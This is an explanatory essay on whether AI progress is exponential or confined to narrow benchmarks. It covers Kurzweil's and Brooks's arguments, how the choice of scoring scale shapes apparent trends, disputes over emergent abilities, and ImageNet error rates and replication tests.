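# Is AI progress exponential, or confined to narrow benchmark tasks?

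## What is the dispute, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising faces, transcribing speech or translating text. From about 2012, AI systems' scores on standard tests rose quickly. Some forecasters believed AI progress was exponential and expected machines with the full range of human ability within a few decades. Critics replied that the gains were mostly in a few perception tasks, chiefly labelling images and transcribing speech, and that a machine could get very good at those without coming much closer to general intelligence.

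### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems learn from examples, called the training set, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers score the system on a separate test set, because a system that had only memorised its training examples would otherwise look better than it is. The two sets usually come from the same source, so a good test score shows that the system can handle new examples of the same kind, but not how well it would handle other kinds.

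Deep learning is the technique behind the gains of the 2010s. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) describes it as a statistical way of classifying patterns with neural networks that have many layers. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. Numbers that stand for the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, pass through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, and the last layer yields an answer such as "car". During training, an algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each connection between units contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the connections to make the right answer more likely. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set off the boom with a network they tested in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned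 from roughly a million examples in about a thousand categories.

A large language model is a deep-learning system trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With some further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. These models played little part in the dispute from 2015 to 2019, but they are central to it now.

"Narrow" ability is ability at one kind of task. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the blogger Tim Urban gave the example of the music service Pandora, which can recommend a song based on a listener's preferences but is no use for dating advice. "General" ability would carry over, as a person's does, to problems that the system's builders did not prepare it for. A machine with that flexibility across all kinds of tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The argument has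 lasted partly because people don't agree on where narrow ability becomes general.

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant factor in each equal period of time. The time it takes to double is called its doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Computing capacity doubled about every 18 months, according to the rule of thumb known as Moore's Law.

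### The case for exponential progress

The best-known version of the exponential claim is older than the deep-learning boom. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they assume the current pace of change will continue, when the pace is rising. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

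Kurzweil's reason is a feedback loop in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. He put this into a small model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Together, these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to how much already exists, so both it and computing power grow exponentially. If total spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate increases over time, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

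For evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method reaches its limits, and he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. But he also argued that a new method takes over as the old one levels off, as had already happened at least four times in computing, so the overall curve continues.

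Kurzweil plotted the price of computation on 49 machines, not the test scores of AI systems. To connect hardware to intelligence, he estimated the computing power of the human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. He granted that hardware on this scale was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the most promising source for the software was a detailed scan of the human brain, which engineers could then copy.

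The dates in Kurzweil's forecast made it famous. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his repeated forecast of a machine that could "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He also forecast that the "Singularity" would come in 2045, merging people with their machines and multiplying human intelligence a billionfold.

In the 2010s others took the argument to a much larger public and tied it more closely to AI. Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, retold the law of accelerating returns for readers of his blog, Wait But Why. In his Wharton talk, he asked the audience to imagine bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. Urban suggested that Washington would have to fetch someone from before the invention of farming to produce an equal shock in 1750. He called AI the main driver of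 exponential change and cited a median expert forecast of 2040 for AGI.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter, writing in a comment on the website Edge that AI was "growing at a pace close to exponential", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The comment later disappeared from the site. Musk said he did not mean narrow AI, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He gave no measure of the growth, pointing instead to what people saw through direct contact with companies like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory.

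### The case that the gains were narrow

At the end of November 2017, a Stanford-led group published the first AI Index to measure activity and progress in AI. According to Stanford News (2017), the idea came from AI100, a long-term study of AI whose organisers wanted figures more often than their periodic reviews could supply. The index's measures included activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and performance, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) also lists a section on areas where machines had approached or passed human performance, and on why such comparisons are difficult.

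Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-wrote the report. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), he said that there had without question been breakthroughs, singling out image classification and voice recognition, but that "we are a long way from artificial general intelligence". The line people tend to remember from the article, that computers trained for these tasks "cannot do much else" and cannot adapt if the task changes slightly, is the reporter's, not Brynjolfsson's. But it fits what several experts interviewed for the report had said, that the systems needed huge amounts of data and did not generalise across problems.

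Brynjolfsson's remark was about how much remained to be done, and it is compatible with substantial progress having already been made. Some readers of the report went further. The columnist Leonid Bershidsky (2017) concluded that researchers were not much closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades earlier.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, had attacked the exponential argument in September, nearly three months before the AI Index came out. His essay describes seven habits of thought that lead to bad predictions about AI, including one he calls "exponentialism". He wrote that an apparent exponential can fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because it was never exponential to begin with. He used the iPod as his example of lost demand. Between 2003 and 2007 the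 storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160, and Brooks used to show research sponsors the series and ask what people would do with all that memory. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPod on sale that year had 128. Once the device could hold anyone's whole music collection, there was little reason to add more storage.

Brooks put AI under the third heading. Moore's Law lasted because a chip only has to register whether a charge is present, so engineers could halve the number of electrons many times without changing the result. Brooks saw no comparable process behind new ideas in AI. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had predicted when it would succeed, and he called the success "an isolated event". He thought more such events might come, but that no law determined how often. He still thought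 people would most likely underestimate AI in the long run.

Brooks also objected to how people interpreted the results. When a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we rightly assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer either question. Brooks used the phrase "confusing performance with competence" for the mistake of seeing a machine do one task well and assuming it can do everything that a human who did it well could also do.

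In January 2018, Marcus, of New York University, gave the most detailed account of why this might be so. He listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor handling of cause and effect, and its trouble with inferences that go beyond what a text states. He traced several of these, including the need for data and the trouble with inference, to a single weakness. He argued that neural networks are good at interpolating between examples they have seen but bad at extrapolating beyond them.

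A small experiment of his from 1997 illustrates the idea. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that 12 gave 12, but he used only even numbers, written in binary. The networks then returned some new even numbers correctly. A person would have seen the rule at once, but the networks failed on all the odd numbers, and might answer 14 for 15. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1.

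Those networks were tiny, and Marcus needed newer cases to show that the problem had persisted. One involved Breakout, a video game in which the player breaks through a wall with a ball. Admirers of a DeepMind game-playing program had said that it discovered the trick of tunneling through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor on slightly altered versions of the game, such as one with the paddle at a different height, and the program failed. In another case, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. When they added an irrelevant but distracting sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

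Marcus thought the successes in vision and speech were real but unsurprising, because those problems have a limited set of possible answers, plenty of labelled data, and test examples that closely resemble the training examples. He wanted researchers to treat deep learning as one tool among several, not to give it up. He opened the paper with a remark by François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, that even in vision and speech the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. Chollet's point differs from Marcus's because it concerns the speed of progress on the narrow tasks themselves.

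Critics had made complaints like these before. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's survey to the one the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made in an earlier round of the debate, but also finds something new in Marcus's list.

### Four questions in one slogan

"AI progress is exponential" and "AI progress is narrow" sound like opposites. They need not be, because each slogan runs several questions together.

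Part of the dispute is over what is supposed to be growing. Kurzweil measured computation per dollar, the AI Index tracked conference attendance as well as test scores, and Musk named no quantity. The answer can depend on which quantity is measured. Felten showed in his second post for Princeton CITP that the ratings of chess programs had climbed in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power available to them grew exponentially.

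The dispute is also about the shape of the growth. Fast improvement over five years might be the start of a long exponential, the steep part of an S-curve, or the single step that Brooks described. The choice of measure matters here too. Felten notes in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that one can always rescale a measure that rises linearly into one that rises exponentially, and vice versa, so someone has to say which measure is the natural one for the task.

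The breadth of AI progress can be measured by counting the kinds of task on which performance has improved. Scores could rise steeply on ImageNet and on Switchboard, a speech test made of recorded telephone calls, and stay flat on everything else, or they could rise on a hundred benchmarks at once.

Rising scores on a hundred benchmarks would not show whether any one system had become more generally able, because engineers might have built a separate system for each benchmark, with its own training data. Brooks said that machine learning in 2017 needed this kind of special preparation for every new field. To judge generality, we need to know whether a system's test score predicts how well it will do on tasks outside the test. The Frisbee caption and the altered game of Breakout are both arguments that, at the time, scores predicted rather little about such tasks.

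A person could therefore accept Kurzweil's curve for the price of computation, accept that error rates in image and speech recognition had fallen quickly, and still agree with Marcus about what the systems lacked. Much of the dispute between 2015 and 2019 was between people answering different questions. It has since moved to computer code and mathematics, where large language models have made striking gains. Critics ask whether those gains depend on answers that a program can check.

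## What would it mean for a test score to grow exponentially?

A quantity that grows exponentially follows the formula x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time. An accuracy score can't follow this formula for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose a system labels 10% of a set of photographs correctly and its accuracy doubles every two years. It reaches 20% after two years, 40% after four and 80% after six, and the next doubling would take it to 160%. So anyone who calls progress on a benchmark exponential must mean that some other quantity, calculated from the score, grew or shrank by a constant factor in each equal period of time.

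### One series on four scales

A hypothetical image-labelling system starts with an error rate of 32%, which halves every two years. The table shows its performance on four scales, using base-2 logarithms.

| Year | Accuracy | Error rate | Negative log of error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 32% | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 2.64 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| 6 | 96% | 4% | 4.64 | 4.58 |
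| 8 | 98% | 2% | 5.64 | 5.61 |

The error rate halves every two years, so it decays exponentially. Accuracy rises by 16 points, then 8, then 4, then 2, so its graph flattens and the method seems to be nearing its limit. The negative base-2 log of the error rises in a straight line, because each halving adds exactly 1.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. They rise a little faster than the negative log of error at first, then almost in step with it, because the log of an accuracy close to 1 is almost zero. The two scales differ more for weak systems. When a system improves from 1% to 2% accuracy, its successes double and its log-odds rise by about 1 (in base 2), but the negative log of error barely changes because the error rate has only fallen from 99% to 98%.

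None of these four columns grows exponentially, but the number of photographs the system labels per mistake does, rising from about 3 to 6, 12.5, 25 and 50.

Even the straight line depends on assuming that the lowest possible error is zero. If 1% of the photographs carry a wrong label in the answer key, a perfect system would still score 1% error. The avoidable error is then 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1%. It roughly halves in the first two years and falls by two thirds in the last two, so the same record shows progress speeding up.

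The writer Sarah Constantin made the mistake with accuracy in a January 2017 blog post surveying how fast computers had improved at games, image recognition, speech and language. She plotted raw accuracy and wrote that progress in image recognition was "slowing down". After someone pointed out the problem, she added a note at the top of the post saying that gains in accuracy must shrink as a system nears 100%, and that on the negative log of error, the ImageNet results had risen roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. In a follow-up that February, she replotted six image benchmarks this way. All showed a rising trend, except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and some of the trends were clearly straight.

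MNIST is an exception, because progress on it slowed even on a logarithmic scale, which removes the slowdown caused by the 100% limit. By Constantin's January figures, the best error rate was 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years and 0.21% within twenty. The first halving took about five years and the next about fifteen.

### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Constantin compared her straight lines with the ratings of chess programs, which Felten had also found to rise in nearly a straight line. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. A player with rating E has a strength of Q = 10^(E/400), and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1.

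Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 rating points every two years. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds double each time, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1, 8:1, 16:1 and 32:1, which is exponential growth. This happens because a rating is a log-odds scale in different units. The program's share of the points from its games rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, flattening much as accuracy did in the table. People can therefore describe the same progress in computer chess as linear if they use ratings, or exponential if they use odds.

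### Scores give an order, not distances

All these scales rank the systems in the same order and differ only in the distances between systems. For most tests, nothing in the test itself determines which distances are right.

Economists have run into the same problem with school tests. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) imagine a perfect test of three skills that pupils learn in a fixed order. Scoring pupils 0, 1, 2 or 3 treats each skill as an equal step. But if the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the last step is surely the largest. If they are reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin, most people would value the first step far more. In their invented class of twenty black and twenty white pupils, the 0-to-3 scale gives a gap of 0.73 standard deviations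 between the groups. Other scales that keep the pupils in the same order give gaps anywhere from 0 to 1.20.

The choice of scale also mattered in real data. Bond and Lang found scales on which the gap in reading scores did not grow at all between kindergarten and third grade, and others on which it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

The same freedom applies to any benchmark on which the best score keeps rising. If we replace each score with the date on which some system first reached it, the systems stay in the same order and progress becomes a straight line, rising one unit a year. If we then raise 2 to the power of that number, progress doubles every year. A straight or exponential graph is therefore evidence of very little until someone gives a reason for the scale that doesn't depend on the graph. Whatever the scale, though, a plateau is still flat and a decline still slopes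 downward. And once forecasters have fixed a scale, later results can depart from the line they drew.

One way to set a scale is to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together, as is done in educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of a single capability number. The score is near 0% when the benchmark is far too hard, near 100% when it is far too easy, and rises roughly in a straight line in between. This puts many benchmarks on one scale and allows for the flattening at both ends. Ho and colleagues grant that one number can't really capture what a model can do, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity. The method also can't establish whether growth is linear or exponential because, as with Elo, one could replace every capability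 number by its exponential, rewrite the formula to match and predict exactly the same scores.

### Units that matter in their own right

Some units, such as dollars, hours of work and numbers of mistakes, let us say how much larger one amount is than another. Ten dollars is twice five dollars. Bond and Lang suggest that test scores could be tied to such a unit through later earnings, much as economists who can't measure satisfaction directly ask how much money would make up for a loss. If AI progress were measured in a unit like this, "doubling" would have a definite meaning.

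This works better than rescaling at will, but it only partly settles the question. If a company used the invented image system to label a million photographs and paid a clerk to fix each wrong label, the improvement in the first two years would save 160,000 corrections, and the improvement in the last two only 20,000. For this company, progress really would have slowed, and raw accuracy would be the right thing to plot.

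Suppose instead that the system must complete a chain of steps in which any mistake spoils the result, with the same error rate at every step and no chance to correct itself. The longest chain it has an even chance of finishing is 1.8 steps at the start, then 4.0, 8.3, 17 and 34, which is close to doubling every two years. People care about both a clerk's corrections and the length of chain the system can finish for their own sake, but the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

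Human working time raises a similar difficulty. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at that success rate. Hours are a sensible unit for someone who pays wages, but they show how much more able models have become only if equal ratios of human time are equally hard steps for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps are not equally hard on METR's software tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

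Tying scores to an outcome also involves a choice. Because most pupils in their data were too young to have earnings, Bond and Lang looked for the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On most of these scales, the gap grew little before first grade but had clearly widened by third, though on one it didn't grow at all over the whole period. In a later paper, they add that adult outcomes solve the problem only for people who accept the chosen outcome as the right measure.

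A claim of exponential growth in AI can be meaningful, and true or false, if it specifies a unit and a use for which that unit matters. Kurzweil's measure, computations per $1,000, meets this condition for claims about the price of computing. Musk's remark doesn't meet it because he didn't specify a quantity.

### Can the choice of score create a sudden jump?

The arithmetic of chains also lay behind a dispute about large language models, this one with model size instead of time on the horizontal axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases in which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable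 numbers in the network). Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule could produce the jump. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, the chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right is about p^L. If p rises through 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right rises through 3, 8, 17, 33 and 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5. Giving credit only for perfect answers therefore makes steady improvement look slow at first and then fast.

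Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. With all-or-nothing marking, performance on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance, which the original tests were too short to detect.

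They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in it appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full marks or none on multiple-choice questions. They also produced sudden jumps in the scores of image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

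Later replies have narrowed the conclusion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This is again a question of units. For someone who needs the sum, the harsh scoring rule may be the right one, in which case the jump in usefulness is real even if its cause was gradual.

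In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained even with partial credit. They compared models' scores during training with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of about 25% until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then climbed. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier, which fits Schaeffer's account better. Du and colleagues argue, however, that a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model grasps the task better.

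Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered a different explanation for sudden jumps, based on random variation between training runs. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to handle the longer numbers and models that hadn't, and the clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they may see a jump when one model falls in the lower cluster and the next larger one falls in the upper.

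The most direct challenge to Schaeffer's argument is to its assumption that the probability p changes smoothly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a single correct token during the training of small language models. It stayed very low, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next, when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. Copying these attention patterns into the earlier version recovered most of the gain. This shows that some jumps happen inside the model, whatever the scoring rule. However, the tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated string, and the models had at most 410 million parameters. A jump during one training run is also not the same as a jump from one model size to the next.

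Test scores can be hard to forecast even when the underlying changes in a model are smooth. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of this difficulty to multiple-choice tests, where the result depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps are.

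### Why an exponential and an S-curve look alike at first

Even when everyone agrees on the unit, a rising series may not show whether the growth will last. The usual alternative to an exponential is a logistic curve, x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when x reaches half of K and is gaining the most units per year. The curve satisfies dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is approximately exponential.

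The logistic curve lies below the exponential it started out on by the fraction x/K, its current value divided by its ceiling. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and half as high at the inflection point. METR says that the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement with that much error could not distinguish the curves before the inflection point. A long series of measurements works better, but the analyst has to estimate the growth rate r and the ceiling K from the same noisy data, and a slightly different growth rate can hide an early bend.

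For example, suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially double about every year. The first has no ceiling, the second has a ceiling of 1,000 and the third has a ceiling of 100. After three years they are 8.0, 7.9 and 7.5. After ten years they are 1,024, 506 and 91.

Epidemiologists face this problem in every outbreak. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, warn that modellers often assume early growth is exponential. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika epidemic in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases became stable only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Outside knowledge can help to estimate when the turning point will come. The mosquitoes that carry Zika become scarce from May each year, so the researchers reasoned that the turning point probably came before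 May 2016.

We know in advance that a benchmark score has a ceiling of 100% or lower, but nobody knows where the ceiling lies for ratings and time horizons, or whether there is one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to time horizons that METR had interpreted as growing exponentially, and put the inflection point in June 2025. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that four kinds of curve, one of them with a ceiling, fitted the past data about equally well.

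The choice of scale also affects how a curve is fitted. METR minimised the errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a miss by a factor of two the same weight for an old, weak model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons themselves, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the result. They say this makes the two fits hard to compare, and they offer theirs as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

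They also proved a result that bears on Kurzweil's argument that new methods take over as old ones level off. If total capability is the product of several components, each on its own S-curve with a later inflection point than the one before, it grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all once the last one has. Their proof assumes a fixed number of components, while Kurzweil assumed that new ones would keep arriving. The curve so far can't show which assumption is right, because it contains no information about methods nobody has invented yet.

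## How fast did image recognition improve, and did the gains hold outside the test?

Much of the evidence for the claim that computer vision was improving exponentially came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on a subset of the collection. *Deep Image* (2015), a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, reports that the subset had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The categories range from steel drums to individual dog breeds. Teams submitted predicted labels for test photographs, and the organisers kept the correct labels secret.

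Each photograph has one official label, although many show several objects. A system could reasonably answer "table" for a picture of a cup on a table when the official label is "cup", so the organisers allowed five guesses per photograph and required only one to match. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

### Eight years of winning entries

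*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' presentation of the final results (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), charts the winning error for every year. The table below uses its rounded figures up to 2013 and more exact figures from other sources after that. The 2014 figure comes from *Deep Image*. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report their own winning result. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from ImageNet's official results for those years.

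| Year | Winning top-5 error | Share of the previous year's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | – |
| 2011 | 26% | 7% |
| 2012 | 16% | 38% |
| 2013 | 12% | 25% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 44% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

The error fell by a factor of about 12.4 in seven years, halving about every 1.9 years on average.

The pace of improvement varied widely around this average. At a constant rate, each year would have removed about 30% of the remaining error, but the actual reductions ranged from 7% to 46%. The error had a halving time of 1.4 years between 2011 and 2015 and 3.0 years between 2015 and 2017.

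The 2012 winner was the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, usually called AlexNet. In percentage points, its improvement of ten over the previous winner is the largest in the table. As a share of the remaining error, though, the improvements of 2014 and 2015 were larger. So it's more accurate to describe 2012 as a change of pace than as a single leap. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, the winner in 2017 would have had an error of about 17%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. (One year is a thin basis for a trend, but it's all the contest offers from before deep learning.)

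Brooks described deep learning as an isolated event. He may have been right that nobody could have predicted when it would arrive, but the event lasted years, and the error fell by another factor of seven over the five contests after AlexNet. Some of that improvement came from new ideas within deep learning. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues won in 2015 with networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a leading design of the year before. Very deep networks had been hard to train, so the team had each group of layers learn a correction to its input instead of a completely new output.

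Some of the drop in the record error rate probably came from more people competing. Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. The record is set by the best entry, so having more entries would lower it slightly even if the typical entry didn't improve.

Wrong labels in the answer key may explain part of the slowdown after 2015. If they kept the measured error rate from falling below 1%, the avoidable error would have fallen from 2.57% in 2015 to 1.25% in 2017. At that pace it would halve every 1.9 years, compared with 3.0 years for the total error. Progress would still have been slower than between 2011 and 2015, when the avoidable error would have halved every 1.2 years on the same assumption.

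Constantin found a roughly straight line on the logarithmic scale with data up to 2016, and expected more computing power to keep bringing steady gains in narrow tasks "at least for a while". Extending the average yearly percentage decline in the winning error from 2010 to 2016 gives about 2.1% for 2017, and the actual winner had 2.25%. That is a decent forecast, but only one year ahead. The test could not be repeated the next year because the 2017 workshop marked the last of the competitions, as ImageNet announced in *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017).

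The winning scores also overstate how accurate the individual networks were. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the 2017 winning entry, by Jie Hu, Li Shen and Gang Sun. The entry combined the answers of several networks, each of which processed several sizes and crops of every photograph. Their best single network, processing each photograph once, had a top-5 error of 4.47% on ImageNet's public validation images, about twice the winning figure. Its top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, was 18.68%.

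Systems also improved in ImageNet contests that required more than naming the main object in a photograph. In the localisation contest, where a system must also draw a box around the object, Park and colleagues show that the winning error fell from 43% in 2011 to 6.2% in 2017. In the detection contest, where a system must find every object from 200 categories in a picture, the winning score rose from 23% in 2013 to 73% in 2017. This score rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

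### Where the human figure came from

Papers and news reports often compare these error rates with a human error rate of 5.1%. That figure comes essentially from one person, the more accurate of two who took the test for the organisers in 2014. Both practised first because the test has a thousand categories, too many to know by heart. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got about 12% wrong.

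The human error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs is about 77 mistakes, with a margin of error from sampling alone of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The first two results below that rate came in February 2015. *Deep Image* lists them as 4.94%, from Microsoft, and 4.82%, from Google's BN-Inception network. Both are well within the margin of error. The 3.57% that He and colleagues reached in December falls outside it, so on this test the best systems had clearly passed the better annotator by the end of 2015. A comparison with the other annotator could put the date in 2013 or 2014. The AI Index put it in 2014, according to Bershidsky's Bloomberg View column, *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer*, but that year's winner, at 6.66%, was still behind the usual human figure of 5.1%.

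Many of the better annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds and species or forgetting that a category existed. A system trained on more than a thousand examples of each category has a large advantage in avoiding these mistakes, and that advantage has little to do with seeing. The claim "better than a human" was true of a task that relies heavily on memory and that people almost never do. The comparison did not include photographs from outside the contest, where critics expected machines to do badly.

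### Fresh photographs from the same source

The AI Index warned, in a passage quoted in Bershidsky's column, that a system's performance "may degrade dramatically if the task is modified even slightly". In 2017 this was mostly an inference from examples. Over the next few years, several research groups measured this effect in image recognition.

The smallest possible change to the task is to replace the test photographs with new ones of the same kind. Researchers had compared designs on the same images for years and kept whichever scored best, so some of the improvement might have come from fitting those particular images. In an extreme case, Baidu's team used extra accounts to check its results against the test set far more often than the rules allowed. After it published *Deep Image*, the organisers discovered this and barred the team for a year.

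In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid online workers the original instructions for checking that each picture matched its label. They tested a wide range of published systems on the new set, from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018.

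Every system's top-1 accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a level that contest winners had reached about five years earlier.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy. The first is chance, since the new photographs may happen to be harder, but with 10,000 photographs this could explain only about one point. The second is what they call the adaptivity gap, the advantage developers gain by tuning their systems to a test set they use repeatedly. The third is a distribution gap, meaning that the new photographs differ systematically from the old ones despite the care taken to match them.

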